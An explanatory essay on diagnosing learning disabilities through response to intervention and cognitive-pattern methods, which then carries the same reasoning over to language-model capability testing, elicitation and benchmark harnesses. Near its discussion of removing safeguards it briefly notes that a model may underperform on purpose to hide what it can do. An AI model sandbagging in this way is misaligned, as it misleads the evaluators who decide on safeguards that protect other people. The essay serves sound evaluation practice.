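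This position has the great advantage of speed. It also avoids cases where a psychologist tells parents that their child, who cannot read, does not qualify for help because of his profile of abilities.

The bare version's weak point is that it moves from "the help did not work" to "the child has a disability" without checking anything in between. In the invented district described earlier, a third of the children who had not responded to well-delivered help had no lasting difficulty. Hardly any researcher defends the bare version in print, and Fletcher and Miciak complain that critics attack it as a straw man.

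### Why non-response may not be a diagnosis

In *Response to Intervention*, a guide for parents and practitioners, school neuropsychologist James Hale supports RTI as a way of teaching but not as a way of diagnosing.

Hale compares RTI to an experiment in which a teacher measures a child's reading, changes one thing about the lessons and measures again. If the child improves, the change is a plausible cause. Taking the help away to see if the child gets worse would strengthen the evidence, but no school would do that. If the child does not improve, the lessons, the teacher, the test or the goal may have been wrong, and the result doesn't show which. Hale allows that non-response might mean more if a school kept the programme, tests and goals the same for everyone, but tailoring help to each child makes that impossible.

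His other argument is that the statutory definition refers to a disorder in basic psychological processes, which progress-monitoring scores do not measure. Kavale, Spaulding and Beam made a related point in a 2009 definition, quoted at length in *Use of Ability Tests in the Identification of Specific Learning Disabilities* (Flanagan, Alfonso and colleagues, 2018). They define a learning disability as a distinct condition that differs from general learning failure because the child has average or better cognitive ability and an uneven profile of strengths and weaknesses. On that definition, a method that cannot distinguish the two does not diagnose learning disability, however well it identifies children who need help.

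Hale wants cognitive testing for children who still struggle after Tier 2. If it reveals a weakness that explains the reading problem, the team can be more confident that poor teaching wasn't the cause, and can choose the next lessons accordingly. Without this testing, the school just gives the child more of what has already failed. The Learning Disabilities Association of America agreed in a white paper by Hale and others, LDA (2022), which calls for looking for a pattern of strengths and weaknesses, evaluating children "whenever necessary", and keeping RTI for prevention.

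### How a pattern method works

Hale's own version, the concordance-discordance model, needs scores for the academic weakness, a cognitive skill that should be related to it, and a cognitive skill that should not be. The child meets the criteria if the third score is reliably higher than each of the first two, and the first two are not reliably different from each other.

"Reliably" refers to the standard error of the difference between two tests. Each score carries some measurement error, and the errors add up. With both tests on the usual scale and reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the smallest difference that counts at the 95% level is:

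1.96 × 15 × √(2 − *r*₁ − *r*₂)

Suppose the reliabilities are .90 for a test of verbal knowledge, .88 for skill with the sounds of words and .92 for word reading. The table applies the rule to Dan and to Ed, another invented second grader.

| | Dan | Ed | Difference needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal knowledge | 102 | 86 | |
| Skill with sounds | 84 | 80 | |
| Word reading | 80 | 76 | |
| Verbal knowledge − skill with sounds | 18 | 6 | At least 13.8 |
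| Verbal knowledge − word reading | 22 | 10 | At least 12.5 |
| Skill with sounds − word reading | 4 | 4 | Less than 13.1 |
| Meets the pattern | Yes | No | |

Ed reads worse than Dan and has nearly the same trouble with sounds, but unlike Dan he has no area of strength. The comparison is the same as the one between Ana and Ben, with three scores instead of two. Hale would say the difference matters because Ed's reading is in line with his other abilities and Dan's is not.

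Dan's diagnosis is also fragile. If he scored 89 instead of 84 on the test of sounds, a difference within one standard error of measurement, the gap from his verbal knowledge would shrink to 13 points and he would no longer qualify. The last condition is odd too, because it counts two scores as matching when the tests fail to show a difference, so less reliable tests make it easier to satisfy.

Another version, which Flanagan and her co-authors call dual discrepancy/consistency, grew out of "cross-battery" assessment, in which psychologists combine parts of different tests to cover a wide range of abilities. Flanagan and colleagues present it as the end of a process that begins with progress monitoring, so they too mean it for children who have not responded to teaching. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, which is hostile to the method, lists its conditions:

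- at least one achievement score and one related cognitive score more than a standard deviation below average;
- general ability in the average range or better;
- gaps between the child's stronger abilities and each weak score that are both statistically significant and rare.

The last two depend on composite scores that only the developers' software calculates. The formula is unpublished, and schools have to buy the software.

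### What happened when researchers applied the patterns

Miciak, Fletcher and colleagues (2013), in *Patterns of Cognitive Strengths and Weaknesses*, applied both methods to 139 adolescents who had not responded adequately to a Tier 2 intervention in middle school. The students had scored below 90 on at least one of three reading tests after the intervention, and then took a set of cognitive tests. The researchers used two cut scores for low achievement. Miciak reported the results in a 2015 conference presentation, *Processing Strengths and Weaknesses for LD Identification*.

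| Method | Achievement below 85 | Achievement below 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-battery | 24 children (17.3%) | 34 children (24.5%) |
| Concordance-discordance | 41 children (29.5%) | 66 children (47.5%) |

In a dissertation on the same 139 children, *Patterns of processing strengths and weaknesses for LD identification*, Miciak tried more cut scores, which identified between 10.8% and 47.5% of the children as having a learning disability. So about half to nine tenths of these poor readers would have been tested and not diagnosed.

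The two methods also picked mostly different children. The overlap percentages in the presentation imply that, at the stricter cut score, 15 of the 50 children who met at least one set of criteria met both. At the more lenient cut score, 17 of 83 met both, when about 16 would be expected by chance.

The cross-battery method identified 24 children at a cut score of 85 and 34 at the more lenient cut score of 90, but only 11 children were in both groups. With concordance-discordance, the lenient cut score kept every child whom the strict one identified and added more. The cross-battery method probably dropped children because a higher cut score makes more of a child's cognitive scores count as weak, and a child with several weak scores no longer has the "otherwise normal" profile that the method requires.

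Changing the tests had a similar effect. Miciak's group gave 177 second graders who had not responded to Tier 2 two sets of reading tests that ought to have been equivalent, and applied Hale's method to each. The method identified 59 children with one set and 62 with the other, but only 36 children were identified both times.

More importantly, the children who met the criteria for diagnosis differed little from those who did not. The dissertation compared the two groups on achievement tests that had not been used to sort them, and mostly found no differences. Fletcher and Miciak describe achievement profiles of almost the same shape and height in both groups. If that is right, the diagnostic tests had divided up children who all read badly in much the same way.

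Miciak also reports on a group of struggling readers who all got the same intensive reading help. He and his colleagues made 39 comparisons to see whether meeting the criteria predicted who would improve. Four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The cognitive information accounted for more than 1% of the differences in final scores in only one of those four. The children's reading scores before the help accounted for 53% to 69% of those differences.

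In a separate simulation, researchers generated 10,000 children and so knew which of them truly had the disability. The cross-battery method flagged 678 children, of whom 353 had it. Hale's method flagged 1,558, of whom 25 had it. Hale's method did so badly partly because true cases must have been very rare in the simulated population. But advocates of these methods should expect true cases to be rare, given how many conditions a child has to meet.

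### What the proponents can answer

An identification rate of 17% or 30% is a fault only if one already believes that nearly all non-responders have a learning disability. Hale argues that children fail to respond for many reasons, so he should expect most non-responders not to have one. In the middle-school sample, 83% of the children qualified for free or reduced-price lunches and 14% were learning English, so it is quite possible that many were struggling for other reasons.

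The middle-school study also used too few tests by the standard of cross-battery guidance, which recommends at least two measures of each broad ability. Its battery had two for processing sounds and apparently only one for most of the others. Practicing psychologists also look at the child's history, follow up odd scores and overrule the numbers if they have reason to, rather than working by formula.

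We should also expect the two groups to read about equally badly, since the researchers had selected all 139 children for reading badly. Proponents care about whether the children need different lessons. A trial in which everyone got the same programme cannot rule out that Dan would have done better with lessons designed around his weakness in handling sounds.

These are reasonable points, and the low identification rate alone proves little. But more testing does not seem to fix the poor reliability. In a simulation that Fletcher and Miciak describe, averaging two tests for each skill doubled the testing time and raised the share of correct classifications by 3% at best. Clinical judgement may well improve on the formula, but somebody needs to show that two psychologists would reach the same judgement about the same child.

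The claim that cognitive tests help with teaching would justify the effort of giving them, but it has little support. Fletcher and Miciak cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Burns and others on how useful different kinds of test are for planning or choosing interventions. The average effect was 0.17 for cognitive tests, 0.43 for reading fluency and 0.48 for phonological awareness. So a teacher deciding how to help Dan would learn more from listening to him read than from his cognitive test scores. Even some defenders of cognitive testing admit that the evidence for it is much weaker than it should be.

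Both sides quote the Department of Education's commentary on the 2006 regulations. Hale cites the statement that RTI "does not replace the need for a comprehensive evaluation". Fletcher and Miciak cite another passage, in which the Department rejects requiring schools to assess psychological processing. The passages are compatible because the law requires the team to look beyond the RTI data but does not specify where.

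### Low achievement, inadequate response and exclusions together

Fletcher and Miciak prefer a combined method, sometimes called a hybrid, which identifies a learning disability when a child achieves poorly, has not responded adequately to teaching that works for most children, and has no other disorder or circumstance that better explains the difficulty. This method adds a full check of other causes to the simple view and leaves out the search for a cognitive pattern. Guidance from OSPI (2024), Washington State's education department, describes the same combination as strong evidence for a learning disability.

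Part of the argument for response to intervention is that the groups it creates differ. Fletcher and others compared typical readers with children who had responded to an intervention and two groups who hadn't. Scores on a range of cognitive tests declined stepwise across the groups, with the non-responders lowest. No one had used these tests to sort the children, so this is some evidence that response to teaching reflects a real difference between them. Other studies found differences in behaviour and in brain activity.

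Fletcher and Miciak acknowledge that this doesn't separate their method from a plain cut-off on reading scores, because any two groups from different parts of the reading distribution will differ on whatever is correlated with reading. They also see these differences as degrees of severity along a continuum, which is not what Kavale and his co-authors mean by a distinct condition. Measuring response does add evidence about the teaching, which the inadequate-instruction rule requires anyway and which no test of a child on one day can provide.

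Hale's complaint still partly applies. After confirming low achievement and poor response and working through the exclusions, the team knows that Dan's difficulty is real and that the usual explanations don't account for it, but not what causes it. Fletcher and Miciak would reply that a handful of test scores from a single point in time can't establish a cause either. The evidence so far favors their side. The combined method relies less on the tests, uses information that the school should already have, and gives Ed the same chance of help as Dan.

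Cognitive and language tests can still be useful. Fletcher and Miciak accept them for ruling out intellectual disability. A test of spoken language is worth giving whenever a child seems to struggle with vocabulary or grammar, because finding a problem would change the lessons. For each test, it makes sense to ask what the team would do differently depending on the result.

### Children who wait

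A careful school can also wait too long, keeping a child in intervention month after month because the next round might work. In 2009 Cecil Reynolds and Sally Shaywitz described this danger as a change from "wait to fail" to "watch them fail". Reynolds has written intelligence tests, so he had a stake in the matter, but the worry doesn't depend on his view of testing. A child in Tier 2 has no right to an individual education plan or to the procedural protections that come with special education, and the parents may not know that these exist.

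A child whom a school flags in September can wait until the following school year for a decision, even if no one misses a deadline. For example, the school might give 8 weeks of monitored classroom teaching, then 15 weeks of Tier 2 and 15 weeks of Tier 3, before asking for consent to evaluate. Federal rules then allow 60 days, or about 9 weeks, for the evaluation unless the state sets its own limit. The total is 47 weeks, and an American school year has about 36.

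The law doesn't allow a school to insist on this sequence. Parents may request an evaluation at any time. The school must also promptly ask for their consent to evaluate a child who has not made adequate progress after "an appropriate period of time", which the regulations don't define.

On January 21, 2011, the Department's Office of Special Education Programs sent state directors a memorandum because it had heard that some districts were using RTI to delay or deny evaluations. The office told them that a district may not reject a referral on the grounds that the child has not been through an RTI programme. A district that doesn't suspect a disability can still refuse to evaluate, but it must explain the refusal to the parents in writing, and they can challenge it.

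In *El Paso Independent School District v. Richard R.* (2008), a federal court in Texas held that a school district had violated a boy's rights. About 13 months had passed since his parent asked for an evaluation, while his school kept referring him to a committee that proposed classroom interventions. The next year, an appeals court overturned the family's award of legal fees, ruling that they had needlessly prolonged the dispute after a good settlement offer.

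In *M.M. v. Lafayette School District* (2014), a federal appeals court in California ruled against a district that had collected RTI data on a boy with reading difficulties but had not given it to his parents. The judges held that without the data the parents could not give informed consent to his evaluation or to the services the district proposed. So a school may not leave RTI data out of the evaluation, even if it uses another method for the diagnosis.

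### When to stop trying and evaluate

Another round of help might show that the child only needed better teaching, but it delays the decision. The school can resolve much of this conflict by running the next round and the evaluation at the same time, because teaching doesn't have to stop while a team gathers evidence. In the example above, asking for consent after the first 15 weeks of extra help would move the decision from week 47 to week 32, and the team would have 9 weeks of data from the second round by then.

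A school could write down a rule like this before any help begins:

1. Each round of help has a fixed length, say 10 to 15 weeks, and an end date that staff don't move.
2. If the whole confidence interval for the child's score is below the benchmark after one round, the school asks for consent immediately and starts a different, more intensive round during the evaluation.
3. If the interval includes the benchmark, the child gets one more round. A child who is still not clearly above the benchmark after that goes to evaluation.
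4. A parent's request, or signs of another disability such as a language disorder, leads straight to the decision on evaluating, whatever tier the child is in.

The numbers are a matter of judgement, but clinical practice gives some support for about two rounds. *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia* reports that the main American and international diagnostic manuals both require the difficulty to have lasted at least six months despite help, which is the length of two 13-week rounds. A third round of much the same programme would add little evidence.

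The decision is harder when a child missed most of the planned help because the teacher was away or the group met half as often as it should have. Starting again, as the inadequate-instruction rule seems to require, would make the child wait longer because the school had failed to teach them. It would be fairer to ask the parents for consent to evaluate anyway and use the evaluation period for closely recorded teaching. Half an hour a day for eight weeks is 20 hours, roughly half of what the Albany children got in their first semester, and that is often enough to see whether a child learns quickly. If the team still can't tell, the regulations let it and the parents extend the deadline by written agreement.

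In the invented district of 1,000 children, evaluating everyone who did not respond to help would mean 57 evaluations if the help was good and 114 if it was poor. That is a lot of work for a few psychologists, but much less than evaluating all 235 children flagged at the start. An evaluation also need not end in a diagnosis, since it may find that the child only needs better lessons.

### State rules and definitions in 2025 and 2026

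The federal limits have not changed since 2006, but states differ widely within them, so a child who qualifies in one state may not qualify in another.

By 2015 a fifth of the states explicitly prohibited using the gap for diagnosis, according to *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia*. Colorado dropped it in 2009. Wisconsin stopped using it for public school pupils in December 2013 and required evidence of inadequate progress after at least two intensive interventions. New York barred it from July 2012, but only for reading disabilities in kindergarten through fourth grade.

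Other states have been more permissive. The Arkansas Department of Education's *Arkansas Technical Assistance Manual* lists the IQ gap, RTI and a pattern of strengths and weaknesses as acceptable methods. Fletcher and Miciak wrote in 2019 that a team in Texas could rely on either a child's response to intervention or such a pattern, which could be a significant variation among cognitive abilities or between one of them and achievement. A state that allows all three methods leaves the choice to its districts, so the method can change when a family moves to another district. States revise these rules one at a time, so the 2015 count is only a rough guide to 2026.

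Definitions of dyslexia have moved toward response to teaching. The International Dyslexia Association's older definition, which many American schools and state laws adopted, described the difficulty as often unexpected in relation to both the child's "other cognitive abilities" and effective classroom teaching. The association's 2025 definition drops the comparison with cognitive abilities and describes difficulties in word reading or spelling that persist even with teaching that is effective for the person's peers.

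This is close to the reasoning behind RTI, but it doesn't require a system of tiers, a number of weeks or a cut score. It also has no legal force, and at least one federal law still conflicts with it. The First Step Act, a 2018 prison reform law, defines dyslexia as an unexpected difficulty in reading for someone who has "the intelligence to be a much better reader". A prison that applied that definition literally would probably have to give an IQ test, while a school can now diagnose the same disability without one.

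## How far the rule fits language models

The reasoning behind the inadequate-instruction rule also applies to language models, because a model's low score, like a child's, has two possible causes. The model may lack the ability, or the test conditions, such as an unclear prompt or too tight a limit on answer length, may have kept it from showing an ability it has. So anyone claiming that a model cannot do something should first rule out bad test conditions.

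Nobody seems to have published this comparison between RTI and model testing, so it is only an argument by analogy, and its value depends on how well the steps match. The nearest published idea is in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (2025), which borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for, roughly, the tasks a learner can manage with help but not alone. For a model, the paper defines the zone as the questions on which worked examples in the prompt improve the answers. It aims to measure and predict which questions those are, not to decide when a failure shows inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) is closer in its wording. It calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the cause may be an unstable output, an ambiguous question or software that misreads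 the answer.

### Matching the steps

In the table, the harness is the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and runs its attempts during a test. Tokens are the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

| In a school | In a model test | How the model test can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classroom teaching | Default prompting, with standard settings | The wording confuses the model |
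| Intervention | Elicitation: better prompts, worked examples, tools, fine-tuning | The testers use a prompt that suits a different model |
| Fidelity | A working harness | The software marks a correct answer wrong |
| Dose: minutes, weeks, group size | Budget: attempts, tokens, effort | The model runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer |
| Non-response | Persistent failure | The testers give up after one round |

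The odds calculation for poor readers after tutoring also applies to language models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability. A model without the ability fails the test 98% of the time and occasionally passes by guessing or remembering an answer. A model with the ability fails 40% of the time when the testers use a default prompt. A failure then raises the chance that the model lacks the ability from 50% to 71%.

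If the testers elicit well, so that only 5% of capable models fail, the chance that a model lacks the capability rises to 95% after it fails. If they work just as hard but a broken harness makes 90% of capable models fail, the chance is 52%, so the testers have learned almost nothing from the failure. A school learns equally little about a student from a semester of badly delivered tutoring.

### Performance and competence

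The idea that a failure may hide an ability is much older than language models. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. Somebody who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines had neglected the distinction between performance and competence. He wants them to treat a machine's failure as psychologists treat a baby's. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists had babies watch puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating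 objects, as if surprised.

Firestone offers three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fair: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. One of his examples is an image-recognition network that labelled a meaningless striped pattern a "crossword puzzle". The answer is less absurd than it looks, because the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

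How much this shows is disputed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, re-analysed the results, and its published peer reviews note that agreement above chance remained. But agreement above chance is weak evidence, because people may pick "crossword puzzle" from a list of poor options without seeing what the network detects.

Firestone also describes failures that persisted after every reasonable allowance, and these are closer to non-response. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone also cites a 2018 study in which Kim and others trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine scored at or near chance. On one of the problems, people needed six examples, while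 the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The networks had only two possible answers and the images were plain, so the test's design is unlikely to explain the failure.

Those networks are outdated, and their scores are not evidence about current systems. But the reasoning is still useful, because the researchers tried to rule out other explanations before concluding that the networks lacked an ability. Firestone says another test might still have found the ability, but far fewer other explanations remained.

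One worry is that people can always think of another allowance to make, so no failure ever counts against a model. Peter Johnston's view of teaching has the same problem, because it implies that no amount of teaching could show that a child has a lasting difficulty. Firestone's standard avoids this because it only requires researchers to test the performance limits that could plausibly matter, or to argue that those limits don't matter.

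Another objection is that the distinction doesn't apply to language models. People struggle with sentences that have several clauses nested inside one another, but they do better with more time. The linguist Katzir objected that "further time and resources are of no use" to a language model, according to *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) also argues that there is no reason to expect more time or working memory to change how these models handle such sentences. If that is right, a model's low score can't be due to testers allowing too little time.

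This no longer holds as a general claim about language models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Testers can limit how many tokens these models use, and raising the limit can let a model correctly answer a question it had got wrong. Another experimental model repeats its internal computation instead of writing anything. In one example, it had to fill in what was too big for some mason jars, in a sentence about making lamps with glow sticks. After a few repetitions its top answer was "jars", which was wrong, and after more it was "glow sticks". These examples involve reasoning problems, not nested grammar, so they don't refute the narrower claim.

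Another reply doesn't depend on time. The 2023 paper on prompting suggests looking for a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and for its performance in its answers to prompts. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison by Hu and Frank (2024) in which testers either ask a model which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or check which one it gives a higher probability. The second method often makes the model look better, because it doesn't also require the model to judge grammar explicitly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which a model couldn't answer in the format a test required, but its probabilities for the possible answers showed the relevant competence.

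The method may matter most for weak models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank drew on a debate about whether hard test formats hide what young children know. They predicted that such formats would lower the scores of less capable models more, and found this in several tasks. A tester therefore has more reason to suspect the format when a small model scores low than when a large one does, although most people would probably suspect it less with the small model.

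### People had practice and the models did not

A dispute about nested grammar comes closest to the situation of a badly taught child. In "the keys that the man near the cabins holds are rusty", the verb "are" must match "keys" despite the nouns in between. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lakretz and others tested people and language models on difficult sentences of this kind in 2022, and people did better.

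Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models got each question with no introduction. He added a few examples to the prompt to make up for this. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced. Those models are old, but anyone comparing people with a current model can make the same mistake.

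The examples may have taught the models the pattern instead of revealing an ability they already had. That distinction matters to a linguist who wants to know what a model learned in training, but much less for a claim that the model cannot do the task. If three examples in a prompt are enough, anyone can get the model to do the task by including them, so the claim is false in the sense that most readers care about.

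A harder objection is that somebody has to decide which part of a task is the ability being tested and which part is an irrelevant obstacle. Webb and others found that models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models did much worse. They took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

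Both sides have a point, because counting is a different skill from analogy, but a person who could solve such puzzles only with the alphabet in its usual order would not be impressive. Millière and Rathkopf propose asking whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system that explain its successes. If it comes from some other part, the obstacle is irrelevant to the ability. This test would settle the matter in principle, but it requires looking inside the model. For a practical claim that a model lacks an ability, it is simpler to test the model with and without the tool and report both scores.

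*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of excusing human mistakes as slips while treating every mistake by a model as evidence that it lacks competence. A tester who expects a near-perfect score from a model should check what people score under the same conditions.

### What it is for a model to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to define "capability" more exactly. They start from the idea that a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. In their version, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

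"Reliably" is needed because a program that produces random text will occasionally answer any question correctly. "Tries" means that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output, which doesn't imply that the model wants anything. Testers can check this by changing the question. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model told to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check.

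Their procedure for testing a capability is to:

1. choose what counts as success and write many questions;
2. put the questions to the model under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts;
3. throw out the answers that were not attempts at the task, using a test chosen in advance;
4. conclude that the model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the rest under any one set of conditions, and lacks it otherwise.

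Suppose a model gets 200 chemistry questions, refuses 80, attempts 120 and answers 90 correctly. Its ordinary score is 45%, but it succeeds on 75% of its attempts. The refusals are a bit like a child's absences from tutoring, which are not evidence that the child can't learn. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on few attempts. If the model had attempted only 6 questions and got 5 right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The model might also refuse hard questions more often than easy ones, which would inflate its success rate on attempts.

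Harding and Sharadin raise some objections themselves. Behaviour alone may not show what task an output was an attempt at, and for a task such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the task. They also discuss a model trained to refuse so perfectly that no prompt can ever get it to write hate speech. Most people would say the training had removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. To fix this, they suggest requiring that the model have at least some real chance of producing an output that performs the task.

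The most serious problem for claims of inability lies in the last step of the procedure. By definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds under *any* set of conditions, but testers can try only several. If the model fails under all of them, they can conclude that it lacks the capability only if they tried the best conditions, or close to them. A school that has tried two reading programmes is in the same position, because a pupil who failed with both might learn with a third. The strength of a negative finding therefore depends on how thoroughly testers searched for conditions that work.

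### Where the two cases come apart

A school has only one Dan, and each round of help takes months of his childhood. Testers can run thousands of copies of a model, each starting from the same state, without harming anyone. If 300 independent attempts with the same prompt all fail, the model's success rate with that prompt is very likely below 1%. But the model might do better with a different prompt, and if the harness misreads the answers, the same error affects all 300 attempts. A second semester of the same tutoring adds little evidence for a similar reason.

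Copying a model also answers James Hale's complaint that a failure to improve doesn't show what went wrong. Testers can change the prompt, tools or scoring one at a time while the model stays the same, and they can remove the help to see whether the score falls.

Teaching changes a child, but prompting doesn't change a model's weights (the numbers set by training). Testers therefore have no growth rate to measure, and the growth criteria for non-response don't apply. Success with a better prompt is also clearer evidence of existing ability than a child's progress is, because the child may have learned something new in tutoring, while the model could already do the task under those conditions. The default prompt will still fail, though, so testers should report the results for both prompts.

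Fine-tuning is more like teaching, since it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model, but they accept that needing only a little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Whether testers should include fine-tuning depends partly on who could do it. A company that publishes a model's weights has to expect strangers to fine-tune it. If users can reach the model only through the company's website, a narrower claim about what the model will do for them there may be enough, as long as the company doesn't present it as a claim about the model itself.

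The costs of a mistake fall on different people. A wrong diagnosis harms the child, who may carry a label for years and get lessons that don't fit. A wrong finding that a model cannot, say, help someone make a weapon may lead its developer to remove a safeguard that protects other people. The opposite mistake costs the developer some needless precautions and inconveniences its users. This asymmetry can go into the odds. If wrongly removing a safeguard is *R* times as bad as keeping one that nobody needs, then removing it makes sense only if:

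Odds that the model lacks the ability > *R*

In the invented example, good elicitation gave odds of 19.6 to 1, which is enough if *R* is 10 but far too low if *R* is 100. To reach odds of 100 to 1 from even odds, the testers' elicitation would have to miss fewer than about 1 capable model in 100, and they would need evidence that it met this standard.

The developer often runs the tests and benefits from finding that the model can't do something, much as a school that judges its own lessons has a reason to blame the child. A model may also underperform on purpose, and then better prompts and larger budgets may not reveal what it can do.

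### What to keep and what to change

Despite these differences, anyone who claims that a model can't do something still has to rule out inadequate conditions first. They also have to keep detailed records, because "we tried hard to elicit it" is no more informative than "Tier 2 in the fall, insufficient progress". Checking fidelity may be easier with models, since testers can save every attempt in full and read the failures.

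Comparison with others also applies to language models, with a change. A school checks how the other children in the group did. Testers can run a model known to have the ability through the same harness. If it succeeds, the harness probably works, but the prompt may still not suit the model they are testing. Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions in which it does best, even if these differ between models.

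The word "lasting" needs replacing when the rule is applied to language models. A learning disability is supposed to last, but a finding about a model applies to one set of weights and the tools that came with it. The next version may do the task easily, so a claim that a model can't do a task should name the version, the tools and the date.

The purpose of testing also changes what a good method has to do. NCLD (2025), a white paper from the National Center for Learning Disabilities, compares the legally permitted ways of identifying a child with a learning disability by their accuracy, how well they support timely evaluation and help, and whether they identify the skills the child needs to work on. Accuracy matters just as much when testing a model, but identifying the skills to work on matters mainly to a developer who wants to fix the weakness through training.

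Timeliness matters much less for language models, and this probably calls for the biggest change to the rule. A school has to stop after a round or two because a child is waiting for help. Testers don't have that constraint, so they can report that a model failed under the conditions they tried and leave the question open. If a developer needs a decision before a release date, it can leave the safeguard in place while testers continue their search, just as a careful school keeps teaching during the evaluation.

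## Eliciting a capability before concluding that a model lacks it

Testers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would have drawn out. The gap can be large. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A tester who wants to keep the gap small could work in roughly this order: define the capability, check the tasks and the harness, run a plain baseline, improve one condition at a time, try the method on a case where the capability is known to be present, read the failures, and stop according to a rule written beforehand. Much of this comes from methods published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

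### What counts as success

The claim that a model "cannot do research mathematics" is too vague to test. The research group Epoch AI describes a far more specific test in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems that Paul Erdős had posed or made popular and that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model solves a problem if it proves or disproves the problem's statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

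Lean makes the marking very reliable, but it also changes which capability the test measures. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom warn that its scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. A failure means that the model did not produce a formal proof within the budget, but it may still have had the right idea.

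For dangerous abilities, the definition usually starts from an attacker. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers ask experts which missing skills would stop, for example, a novice from making a biological weapon, and then test whether the model supplies them. The definition also has to cover the attacker's resources, because a claim about what an amateur could get out of a chatbot in an evening needs much less elicitation behind it than a claim about what a government laboratory could get.

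### Checking the tasks and the harness

A model can fail a task because nobody could pass it. To rule this out for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, the organisation ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve every game.

Unsolved mathematics is harder to check this way. Another of Epoch AI's benchmarks requires models to construct a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties, and Epoch estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Epoch also removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs that marked the answers could miss correct ones. The Erdős benchmark mostly avoids the problem of missing solutions, since a model can either prove or disprove a statement.

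The harness for the Erdős problems also had a fault. Epoch meant to give each attempt $300 of computing, but OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs at the rates of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost about twice as much, so attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had spent $545 to $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom corrected this afterwards by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because Astra's budget display showed about $140 still available when it had really spent $300, and a model with the correct figure might have paced itself differently. The error resembles a school recording thirty hours of tutoring when the child received nineteen, except that Astra received extra help and the logs were good enough for the error to be found.

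### A baseline, then one change at a time

The baseline is an ordinary run with a simple prompt and default settings. It shows roughly what a casual user would get, and testers need it to measure any later gain. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, UK AISI asks its researchers to settle on the baseline and the type of analysis and to run a small pilot study. The researchers also report changes that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

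Next the testers change one condition at a time. Each possible change, or lever, deals with a different explanation for failure.

| Lever | Explanation it deals with | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and examples | The model misread the task or the answer format | Staff time |
| Reasoning settings | The model answered with too little working | Usually more tokens |
| Context management | The model lost track of its earlier work | Engineering time |
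| Tools | The model lacked something its users would have, such as a way to run code | Engineering, and a secure place to run the code |
| Number of attempts | Bad luck | The cost of one attempt, multiplied |
| Token budget | The test cut the model off | Much longer runs |
| Fine-tuning | The model refused, or needed a little practice | Training data, and access to the weights or a training service |

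Testers should try these changes on practice tasks and set the real test tasks aside. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% whichever prompt it gets, and a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks. The best prompt will score about 59% on average, just by luck. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call re-running a test under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". An inflated score makes testers less likely to conclude wrongly that a model lacks a capability, but it can still lead them to keep a useless prompt and drop a good one.

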